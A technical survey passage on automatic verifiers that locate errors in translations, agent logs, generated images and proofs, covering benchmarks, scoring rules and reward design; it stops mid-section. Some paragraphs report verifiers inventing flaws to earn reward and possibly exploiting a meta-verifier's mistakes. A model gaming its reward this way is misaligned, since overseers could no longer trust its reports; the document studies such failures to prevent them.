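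Suppose a system translates the French "Le train part à 18 h" as "The train will be departing at 8 pm". "18 h" means 6 pm, so "8 pm" is a major error. An annotator might also mark "will be departing" as a minor error, because "leaves" would be more natural. The MQM scoring that WMT (2025) used subtracts 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, so this translation would score −6 if both errors were marked.

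Because omissions leave no words to mark, the 2026 WMT contest has a separate field for them. Consistency errors, such as a translation using two names for the same character, have no single position, and the system described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) leaves them out of its span output.

Automatic evaluators find error spans in two main ways. XCOMET, a common baseline, labels the tokens of the translation. GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, writes out each faulty span with some of the surrounding text. If "bank" appears twice and only the second is wrong, the surrounding words show which one is meant. The two systems performed similarly.

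Neither people nor models agree closely on which parts of a translation contain errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares both on a 2023 WMT test set. Two human annotators reached a span-overlap F1 of at most 0.51 with each other, while four language models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, reached 0.39 to 0.44 against human annotators. The best model therefore came close to the level of agreement between people, but that level is low enough to make the human marks an unreliable standard. The models did particularly badly on rare kinds of error.

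This disagreement may also make human marks less useful for training. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that training on human labels alone improved only slightly on the baseline. Cohere switched to labels from a strong language model and suspected that inconsistent human annotation explained the small gain.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reported that evaluators still struggled to detect errors accurately and to balance precision and recall. Large models may not be essential for this work. The title of the 2026 findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

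### Mistakes in agents' logs

Suppose an agent has to report a company's revenue. It opens a draft of the accounts instead of the final version at action 6, then finds at action 40 that two totals don't match. The sum at action 40 may be correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". A verifier also has to ignore harmless mistakes, such as opening the wrong web page and immediately going back.

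Who&When is a benchmark for this problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. The verifier has to name the agent responsible and the step with the *decisive error*, the mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the original run and τ′ the run after correcting agent i's action at step t, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted. Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if

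Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Read literally, the definition is too broad. It allows later actions to be corrected too, so fixing a harmless early mistake could lead to a successful run. In practice, annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, which is partly a matter of judgement. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

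Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or decide which half of the log contained the error and repeat the process on that half. Unlike the binary search used on mathematical solutions, the last method relies only on the model's own reading of the log, and one wrong choice rules out the step with the decisive error.

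The best result was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent, but only 14.2% for naming the exact step. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, the best result for the step was 8.77%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) found similar difficulty with a different benchmark of 148 long, human-annotated logs, on which the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Some newer work tries to make the logs easier to search; *TraceSIR* (2026), for example, condenses each log into a structured format before looking for the cause of a failure. Other researchers have several agents attempt the same task and compare the results, which can improve the final output without finding the decisive action in any one log.

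### From disagreement to a claim to check

The simplest way to use several attempts at a task is to score each one and keep the best. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with finer scores than a model would normally write. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the method records 3.4 instead of 3, which makes ties less common. It reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The method scores whole solutions and doesn't locate errors, but its scores can also track an agent's progress, so a sudden drop might suggest where to look for an error.

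*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between attempts to decide what to check. The system gives the verifier access to ten attempts and to the files that the agents worked with. The verifier is the same model that produced the attempts, and it never sees the reference answer or the grading rules.

In an example for VeriHarness, three attempts report a company's revenue for 2025. Two give $100 million and one gives $120 million. The disagreement shows which claim to check, and VeriHarness's disagreement resolver looks for evidence to settle it. It finds that the first two attempts used a draft and the third used the final report, so the correct figure is $120 million, although a majority vote would have chosen $100 million.

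All three attempts also give the currency as dollars, although it should be euros. Comparing the attempts can't reveal this error because they agree, so another part of the system, the consensus challenger, looks for ways shared claims could be wrong. It checks the source and finds the correct currency. The model then reviews both sets of findings in a fresh context, chooses the best attempt and plans any corrections.

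The researchers define disagreement with entropy, a measure of how widely answers vary. If a share π(v) of the attempts gives answer v, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

H is zero when every attempt agrees on a claim, and the claim counts as disputed if H is any higher. In a test of this measure with Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, at least one attempt had the right answer for 74% of disputed claims, but the most common answer was right for only 47%. Of the unanimous answers, 34% were wrong.

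The table shows average scores over five benchmarks of office and coding work. Each method had the same ten attempts to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Verifier with file access only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
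| Best possible choice of attempt | 62.7 | 63.1 |

About half of VeriHarness's gain from choosing among attempts came from file access alone. The rest came from its checking procedure and a library of common mistakes. With Opus, the system scored 54.3 using only the disagreement resolver and 52.6 using only the consensus challenger, so the two found partly different errors.

Errors shared across attempts remain difficult to catch. On APEX-Agents tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing with VeriHarness improved the score by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 points where the answers differed. The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim, but it failed to reject many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

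In translation, too, agreement between evaluators can help choose between proposed error spans but can't find an error that every evaluator missed. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in translations of Arabic dialects. The system's submitted spans scored 0.4982. Extending them to text that at least two other systems had marked lowered the score to 0.4951, and combining the spans of all eleven systems lowered it to 0.4897.

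### When a location counts as correct

The three fields measure error location so differently that their results can't be compared directly. For invented facts, Obeso and colleagues gave the probe entities that Claude had already marked. An entity's score was the highest score of any token in it, so the probe didn't have to find the entity's boundaries, and false alarms on words outside the entities didn't count. On mathematics problems, they gave each solution a single score, so the probe's good results there don't show whether it can locate the error.

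Translation evaluators have to find the error boundaries themselves, and their scores depend on how much credit a partial match gets. In the train example, suppose an evaluator marks "at 8 pm" as a major error and misses "will be departing". It has found the major error but included one extra word. The scores below are for this single translation.

| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
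| Spans must match exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap counts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Count shared characters across the translation | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Partial credit for each span (MPP) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MPP weighted by severity | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza tested such rules in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2026) by lengthening evaluators' spans. When any overlap counted as a match, scores rose even though the locations became less precise. Under exact matching, a small change made scores fall almost to zero. Counting characters, as WMT did in 2025, gives long errors more weight than short ones, so in the example, missing the clumsy "will be departing" lowers the score far more than finding the error in the time raises it.

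Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend MPP, which pairs each predicted span with at most one human span and calculates overlap separately for each pair. WMT adopted it for 2026 and added weights of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. A predicted span with the wrong severity gets less credit.

How scores are averaged matters even more. On part of the 2025 WMT data, the submission AutoLQA41 ranked first of 13 under MPP when Perrella and colleagues averaged the scores of individual translations, but last when they pooled the errors from all translations. Many translations have no marked errors, and an evaluator gets a perfect score on each by reporting nothing. Averaging by translation can therefore reward an evaluator that rarely reports errors, so Perrella and colleagues recommend pooling.

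Who&When's main score counts an answer as correct only if the verifier names the exact step, while a second score also counts answers within a set number of steps. An answer that is one step off is less useful in an action log than in a translation, because the neighbouring action may belong to a different agent and have nothing to do with the failure.

VeriHarness avoids the problem by scoring the finished work. The score is closer to what a user cares about, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier located the errors.

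## Locating faults in generated images

An image verifier has to look for two kinds of fault. An *artefact* is a defect that would look wrong whatever the prompt, such as a hand with six fingers. A *mismatch* is a difference between the image and the prompt, such as three cats when the user asked for two.

A verifier has to compare an image with its prompt to find mismatches, such as the wrong number of cats, but it can spot artefacts, such as a six-fingered hand, from the image alone. Under the annotation rules that Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote, green eyes are a mismatch if the prompt asks for blue ones, while misshapen eyes are an artefact. Mismatches include missing objects and wrong colours, positions, actions or styles. Artefacts include garbled lettering, impossible shadows and melted textures. Deliberate distortion, as in a cubist portrait, is not a fault.

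Mismatches also tend to take up more of the picture than artefacts do. In one example, the prompt asks for a ballerina doing an upside-down star jump on a skateboard, but the image shows her standing upright. The verifier's box for the wrong pose covers about a third of the picture, while its box for one artefact, a malformed hand, covers about 0.2%. Across the dataset, the average mismatch box has 9.9 times the area of the average artefact box, which makes artefacts much harder to mark precisely.

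### Points and heatmaps

Liang and colleagues collected the marks for their heatmaps in RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 images. They estimated that only about 10% of the images in the larger collection they drew on had no artefacts. Besides marking faults and words in the prompt, annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

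Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all of this. It processes the image and the prompt together, so its features for each part of the image can also reflect the prompt. It uses these features to produce one heatmap for artefacts and another for mismatches. It also repeats the prompt and tags each word that the image doesn't match. If the prompt is for a yellow cat and the image shows a black one, the model should tag "yellow".

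The model was much better at locating artefacts than mismatches. On images with marked faults, the correlation between its heatmaps and the human ones was 0.556 for artefacts and 0.212 for mismatches, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Liang and colleagues suggest that mismatch regions are less well defined, so the human marks are noisier. The word tags can also cover missing objects, but the model tagged only 34.1% of the words people had marked, and 61.3% of its tags were correct.

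### Reasoning before the heatmap

A heatmap shows where a fault is without explaining it. *ImageDoctor* uses a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that lists boxes around suspicious regions, explains what it sees in them, and then scores the image. The model also produces a special token that determines which heatmap a separate decoder draws. The researchers trained it on RichHF-18K, which has no boxes, so they derived boxes from the human heatmaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the example explanations, given the human marks and scores.

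This improved the scores far more than the fault locations. The correlation with human ratings of how well an image matched its prompt rose from 0.474 with Liang and colleagues' model to 0.808. The correlation for heatmaps rose only from 0.556 to 0.571 for artefacts and from 0.212 to 0.225 for mismatches.

Listing the suspicious regions as boxes first helped with location, although this was only an intermediate step toward a heatmap. In a test before the final stage of training, removing this step lowered the correlation for mismatch heatmaps from 0.224 to 0.160, while the average correlation for scores barely changed, from 0.720 to 0.714. Keeping the boxes but removing the written discussion lowered the two figures to 0.190 and 0.708.

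### A separate box for each fault

Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the heatmap with a list of faults, in a format called Structured Defect Grounding (SDG). The verifier gives each fault a box, a type, a reason and an importance score from 1 to 100. In the ballerina example, the wrong pose scores 95 and each malformed hand scores 22. A program can count the faults, sort them by importance or send one to an image editor. Because the model writes the boxes as text, the system needs no separate decoder. Boxes work poorly for faults that are very small or spread over a wide area.

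SDG-30K is a dataset of 30,096 images for training and testing verifiers that locate faults in generated images. Four newer generators, FLUX.2-dev, Z-Image-Turbo, LongCat-Image and SANA-1.5, each supplied about a quarter of the images. The 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours in total, or just over two minutes per image. They drew boxes around faults without suggestions from a model, then checked the whole image again for faults they had missed. They had to give a concrete reason for each box, such as "left hand has six fingers", and could not write comments like "looks wrong". If a prompt mentioned an unfamiliar person or landmark, they looked it up.

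Faults were still common in these newer images. About 35.5% had only artefacts, 16.3% had only mismatches, 23.1% had both, and 25.1% had neither.

Gemini 3 Pro assigned the importance scores and also translated and expanded the annotators' short Chinese reasons. To check the scores, two people rated 250 boxes each on a five-level scale without seeing Gemini's ratings. They chose the same level as Gemini for 64.8% of the boxes and were within one level for 97.2%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement because the middle level covers scores from 40 to 69 and most of Gemini's scores were between 30 and 80. Someone who always chose the middle level would also be within one level nearly every time.

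Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the dataset to train a detector based on Qwen3-VL-4B, another small vision-language model. They first trained it to imitate the annotated answers, randomly shifting each box coordinate by up to 1% of the image's width or height so that the model wouldn't overfit to the exact positions of hand-drawn edges. They then trained it further with GRPO, using rewards for the boxes, reasons and importance scores.

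### How to score a set of boxes

Even a small shift lowers intersection over union (IoU) noticeably. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels, and the verifier's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. With a shift of 30 pixels, it is 7,000 / 13,000 = 0.54. Both boxes would pass the common threshold of 0.5, but a box 20 pixels too far to the right and 20 pixels too low would fail, with an IoU of 0.47.

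The same shift lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a box is 40 pixels square, a sideways shift of 20 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. A square box with ten times the area is about 126 pixels wide, and the same shift lowers its IoU only to 0.73.

An image may have several faults, so the scoring program also has to pair predicted boxes with true ones. SDG-Eval, the scoring method for SDG-30K, uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. A predicted box can only match a true box for the same type of fault.

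Pairing the closest boxes first can make a predicted box fail when a different pairing would let it pass. Suppose an image has two malformed hands that partly overlap. Predicted box A has an IoU of 0.60 with the first hand and 0.55 with the second. Box B has an IoU of 0.55 with the first hand and 0.09 with the second. If A is paired with the first hand, its closest match, B is left with the second hand and fails. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with the second hand and B with the first, so both pass with an IoU of 0.55.

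BoxF1 then combines the results:

BoxF1 = 2M / (G + P)

BoxF1 is 2M / (G + P), where G is the number of true boxes, P is the number of predicted boxes and M is the number of pairs of true and predicted boxes that reach the IoU threshold. If an image has four true artefacts and the verifier reports five, two of which match, BoxF1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 5) = 0.44. Missed faults, invented faults and duplicate boxes all lower the score. SDG-Eval adds up the counts for all the test images before calculating BoxF1, so an image with many faults affects the score more than an image with one.

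### How well models find the boxes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their detector on 1,151 images, alongside GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions but no training for the task. The table shows BoxF1 against the original annotators' boxes at two IoU thresholds. The last row shows the scores of the 16 people who marked the same images again.

| Source of the boxes | Artefacts, 0.1 | Artefacts, 0.5 | Mismatches, 0.1 | Mismatches, 0.5 |
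|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.035 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.337 | 0.200 | 0.464 | 0.307 |
| Trained detector, before GRPO | 0.402 | 0.255 | 0.499 | 0.376 |
| Trained detector, after GRPO | 0.404 | 0.263 | 0.511 | 0.387 |
| New human annotators | 0.462 | 0.278 | 0.563 | 0.409 |

GPT-5.4 often found roughly the right area but rarely drew an accurate box around an artefact. Its artefact score fell from 0.237 at the loose threshold to 0.035 at the strict one. Its score for mismatches fell much less, as expected given their larger boxes. Its descriptions of artefacts were nearly as close to the reference as the trained detector's when its box overlapped a true one by at least 0.1, with a similarity of 0.868 compared with 0.904.

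The trained detector did better than both general models, but it had the advantage of learning from 28,945 images that came from the same four generators as the test images and followed the same annotation rules. The result shows that training helps with this task, but it is weaker evidence of how the detector would do on images from other generators.

### What human disagreement means for the scores

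The human scores are low. If two people each mark 100 artefacts in the same images, a BoxF1 of 0.278 means that about 28 of each person's boxes match at an IoU of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises this to about 46, so in about 18 cases they marked roughly the same place but drew different edges. The other 54 boxes in each set have no match even at 0.1, which suggests that most of the disagreement is about which faults are there or are worth marking.

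A box that matches nothing in the reference may therefore mark a real fault that the original annotators missed or ignored, but it still counts as an error.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the human scores as an upper bound, but their detector exceeded one of them when they ran the GRPO stage without written reasoning. This version scored 0.288 on artefacts, compared with 0.278 for the new annotators. That doesn't show it was better than people at seeing faults. It had trained on thousands of the original annotators' boxes, so it may have learned their habits, such as how tightly they drew a box and which small flaws they let pass. The new annotators did the same task without sharing those habits. On mismatches, this version scored 0.352, compared with 0.387 for the version with reasoning, so writing out what the prompt requires seems to help the verifier compare the image with the prompt.

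How accurate a location must be also depends on its use, so a single IoU threshold can't suit both image editing and generator training. A box that is twice as wide and twice as high as the fault has an IoU of only 0.25, even if it covers the fault completely. It would fail a threshold of 0.5, but an image editor given the box and a written instruction might still make the right repair. If the same box were used to train a generator, three quarters of the penalty would fall on sound parts of the image.

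One alternative is to show people each predicted box and ask whether the fault is real. Verifiers would then get credit for faults that the original annotators missed, but people would have to judge every new verifier's output and search the images themselves for faults the verifier missed.

### False alarms on clean images

SDG-Eval separately measures how often a verifier correctly reports no faults in a clean image. The table shows the complement, which is the share of clean images with a false alarm. An image counts as clean for artefacts if the original annotators marked no artefacts, even if they marked a mismatch. It counts as clean for mismatches if they marked no mismatches, even if they marked an artefact.

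| Source of the boxes | False alarms, artefacts | False alarms, mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 32.8% |
| Trained detector, before GRPO | 30.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained detector, after GRPO | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| New human annotators | 22.6% | 18.2% |

With the instructions they were given, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro reported an artefact in almost every image, including around 90% of the supposedly clean ones. Some of these reports may be right, since the new annotators also found artefacts in 22.6% of the supposedly clean images, but that is too few to explain the 90% rate. A report from either model was therefore weak evidence of an artefact, and someone using them to repair images would often change parts that had nothing wrong with them.

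GRPO made the trained detector raise false alarms more often, possibly because of the reward. The location part of the reward is −0.8 when the detector reports no faults in an image that has some, −0.3 when it reports a fault in an image that has none, and 0.3 when it correctly reports none. Since three quarters of the images have at least one fault, the detector may learn to report a fault when it is unsure. GRPO raised BoxF1 at the strict threshold by only about 0.01 for each type. The version before GRPO looks like the better choice for screening images that are mostly good.

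False alarms can go unnoticed when nearly every test image has a fault. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared their SDG detector with ImageDoctor on the RichHF-18K test set, scoring only whether each system detected that an image had a given type of fault. At the lower of two heatmap thresholds, ImageDoctor had an F1 of 0.952 for artefacts and the SDG detector 0.812. For mismatches, ImageDoctor had 0.250 and the SDG detector 0.655.

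Liang and colleagues found artefacts in 926 of the 995 test images and mismatches in 851, so a program that flagged every image would get an F1 of about 0.96 for artefacts and 0.92 for mismatches, higher than either system's scores. Comparing the two systems still shows how rarely ImageDoctor's heatmaps respond to mismatches. ImageDoctor flagged only 14.3% of the images that had one, compared with 50.0% for the SDG detector, which had never been trained on this dataset.

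### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier can also be right that an image is faulty but wrong about the fault. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tests for this with ViVerBench, a benchmark of 3,594 items. Each item pairs an image with a description or claim, and the verifier has to judge whether they match and, if it answers "false", explain why. Half the items are true. The 16 tasks include checking objects, counts, physical plausibility, charts, mazes and boxes drawn on an image.

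For several tasks, experts started with a matching image and prompt, then changed a detail in one to create a false item. Scripts generated the mazes and some other tasks, and the remaining items came from existing datasets. Five other experts checked the items, and ten more took the test. If people often got an item wrong, a new group of experts rechecked it, and the researchers removed incorrect items and clarified ambiguous ones.

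People scored 0.932 on ViVerBench, far above their agreement on boxes in SDG-30K, but the tasks are very different. Each ViVerBench item is a yes-or-no question, often about one deliberate change, and the items were filtered to remove any with a disputable answer. For SDG-30K, people had to find every fault in an ordinary generated image and decide where each one ends.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scored each model in two ways. The first score counts only the verdict. The second also requires a correct explanation when the model rightly answers "false". GPT-4.1 decides whether the explanation agrees with the reference.

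| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| GPT-5 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| Seed 1.5-VL | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.715 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.661 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o | 0.645 | 0.578 |

Every model tested scored lower when its explanation counted toward the score, and Seed 1.5-VL moved into first place. GPT-5's score fell by 0.057. Only the false items, which make up half of the total, require an explanation, so this drop means that GPT-5 gave the right verdict with a wrong explanation on about 11% of them.

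The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.696 to 0.688 when checking which objects were in a scene, so it nearly always had the right reason for a correct "false". Its score fell from 0.659 to 0.505 on counting and from 0.507 to 0.317 on mazes. Guessing would score 0.5 on verdicts alone, so many of its correct verdicts on mazes were probably luck. The second score can be too low if an image has a real fault that is missing from the reference explanation, although the checks on the items should have made this uncommon.

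Newer models still score below people. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists ViVerBench scores, out of 100, of 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, 74.8 for GPT-5.2, 75.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.0 for Seed2.0 Lite. GPT-5.2 is level with GPT-5 if these scores count only verdicts, and about six points ahead if they also count explanations. Either way, the best score is 13 points below the human one. The team behind the Seed models also helped to create the benchmark, and all four models now have successors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the score of a small Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, from 65.4 to 68.0 by training it partly on boxes.

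ViVerBench doesn't require the verifier to mark where the fault is, and a verifier can explain a fault correctly but mark the wrong area with its bounding box. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) scored explanations and boxes separately on pairs of images and sentences. The faults came from both models that describe images and models that generate them. GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 for its explanations, but only 17.4% of its boxes were correct at an IoU (overlap) threshold of 0.5. The share was 34.1% at 0.3 and 6.5% at 0.7. GPT-5 also judged the explanations, including its own, so its explanation score may be too high.

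A larger Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-30B, showed the opposite pattern. Its explanations scored 62, but 22.8% of its boxes were correct at a threshold of 0.5. The models' boxes were mostly about the right size, which suggests that many were in the wrong place.

Gao and colleagues then trained a model on about 35,000 examples that people had marked. The share of its boxes that were correct at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, while its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58. The model could already explain many of the faults before this training, which mainly improved its ability to locate them.

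## Training a verifier to point to the right place

The simplest reward for training a verifier depends only on whether its verdict matches the label. If half the training images are faulty, a verifier that guesses is right half the time. A verifier can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose it rejects a picture of three cats because it falsely reports a fifth leg on one of them, when the real mistake is the number of cats. It still gets the full reward, and training makes both the correct verdict and the false report more likely.

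### What a verdict-only reward leaves out

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier called OmniVerifier-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, using about 28,000 pairs of images and prompts. The reward weighted the correctness of the verdict and the format of the answer 9 to 1, and did not depend on the explanation. On ViVerBench, their benchmark of true-or-false image checks, verdict accuracy rose from 0.570 to 0.653. When a correct "false" verdict counted only if its explanation was also correct, the score rose from 0.523 to 0.559, less than half as much. On the robotics task, verdict accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.728, while the stricter score fell from 0.627 to 0.424. Part of the gap between the two scores may arise because the trained model answers "false" more often, so more of its verdicts need a correct explanation.

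The same thing happens with text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. They counted a critique as flawed if it missed the main points of a human expert's critique. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, the figure was 44.2%. On mathematics problems, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because few wrong methods give the right number. Zheng and colleagues' results showed that this doesn't hold for hard problems.

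Training a model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of human experts' reasons that a model also gave. This share fell from 25.1% to 21.1% after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37.2% when the reward also depended on the reasons. The verdict-only model cited specific evidence, such as the exact place of an error, less often and made more vague remarks, such as "the code has a logical error". Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of the total. Such reasons don't help repair an answer, even when the verdict is right.

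A reward based only on the verdict can teach a model almost nothing if the model already gets the verdict right. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which factors had determined each decision. The models already stated the decision correctly nearly every time, so in 137 of 150 steps all the answers in a group got the same reward, and the GRPO-style training had no differences to learn from. The quality of the explanations drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. With an exact reward for the reasons, it rose to an average of 0.871.

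### Checking whether the fault exists

Meta-verification addresses this by checking the verifier's own output. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, introduced it for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their verifier reads a proof, describes any problems and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. At first, the reward depended on the format of the answer and on the score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the second part was

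R<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier could therefore get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The grade depended on whether the problems it described were real and whether they justified its score. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

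R = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0, and the verifier gives it 0 but marks a correct step as wrong. Under the old reward, the verifier gets 1. If the meta-verifier detects that the reported error doesn't exist and scores the analysis 0, the new reward is 0.

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. DeepSeek's proof generator, trained with this verifier, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that result reflects the whole system and doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed.

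Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and several meta-verification runs vote on whether to confirm each analysis that reports a problem. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no reported problem, it gets a perfect score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. It relies on the idea that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. Its weakness is that a flawed proof gets a perfect score if the verifier misses the flaw in every analysis.

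Checking a critique also isn't easy for a model that hasn't been trained to do it. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked language models to judge 49 critiques. Without a reference, GPT-5-mini judged 49% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 86% and 92%. A meta-verifier therefore seems to need either special training, like DeepSeek's, or a reference to compare with.

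Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *AdvancedMathBench*, having experts mark errors in university-level proofs. The experts read each proof to the end, even after finding an error, because an early slip in notation may be harmless while a later gap invalidates the argument. They recorded the first fatal error and the steps with minor errors separately. A language model then graded each verifier's output against these notes, and its grades agreed with expert grades 96.7% of the time. By this standard, even strong verifiers often reject a proof for poor reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation.

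Kong and colleagues also ran a comparison that is missing from DeepSeek's results. They trained the same model once with a reward for verdicts alone and once with the meta-verification reward, then tested both versions' verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The verdict-only version rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and the meta-verification version rejected 72.1%. They accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs (65.5% and 66.1%). Rewarding the reasons may have improved the verdicts, but the difference is fewer than five proofs.

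### Planting errors with known boxes

An expert's notes are an expensive reference. With images, researchers can make a cheaper one by introducing an error themselves and recording where they put it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this for OmniVerifier-M1, the successor to OmniVerifier-7B. They used the earlier verifier's data, which starts from complex generated images and from photographs in LVIS, a public collection. Two methods turn these into matching and mismatched pairs.

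- **Change the prompt.** GPT-5 writes a detailed prompt that fits the image. It then alters the prompt by adding or removing an object, changing an attribute or changing a spatial relationship. It also supplies a box for the part of the image affected by the change.
- **Change the image.** A segmentation model, SAM 2.1, outlines every object in the image. The researchers choose one, and an image generator paints over it. The prompt still describes the object, so the altered image no longer matches, and the object's outline gives the box.

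If the image shows a red mug beside a blue plate, the first method might change the prompt to ask for a green mug and put the box around the mug. The second would erase the mug and put the box around the gap. GPT-5 includes the object's position in the prompt so that the verifier can work out where something is missing.

The second method's boxes should be reliable, because they come from the outline of a real object. The first method's boxes depend on GPT-5, which usually misplaced its boxes when Gao and colleagues had it look for faults. Marking a change it has just made is easier, but training still treats any misplaced box as correct. A final filter kept only the examples on which another vision-language model, Seed 1.5-VL, reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 over ten attempts. This removes many bad labels, and probably also many examples with errors that are hard to see.

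### How the box enters the reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues first combined verdict and location in a single reward, which they call joint training. For an image that matches its prompt, the reward is

R = R<sub>format</sub> + R<sub>verdict</sub>

For a mismatched image, it is

R = R<sub>format</sub> + R<sub>verdict</sub> × R<sub>location</sub>

R<sub>verdict</sub> is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R<sub>location</sub> is 1 if the verifier's box reaches an IoU of at least 0.6 with the known box, and 0 otherwise. A box of the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by up to a quarter of its width. A box that covers the whole error passes if its area is at most 1.67 times that of the known box. Marking the entire image only works when the error fills at least 60% of it, so the location is much harder to guess than the verdict. A near miss with an IoU of 0.55 scores 0, the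 same as a box in the wrong corner.

*Decoupled training* makes the verdict and the location separate tasks. The verdict task uses every image, half of them matched and half mismatched. The mismatched images are also used in the location task, where only the box affects the main reward. The verifier can therefore learn from a well-placed box even on an image that it would have accepted in the verdict task. It has to learn when to report no error from the verdict task, because the location task contains only faulty images.

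### Why joint training weakens the location signal

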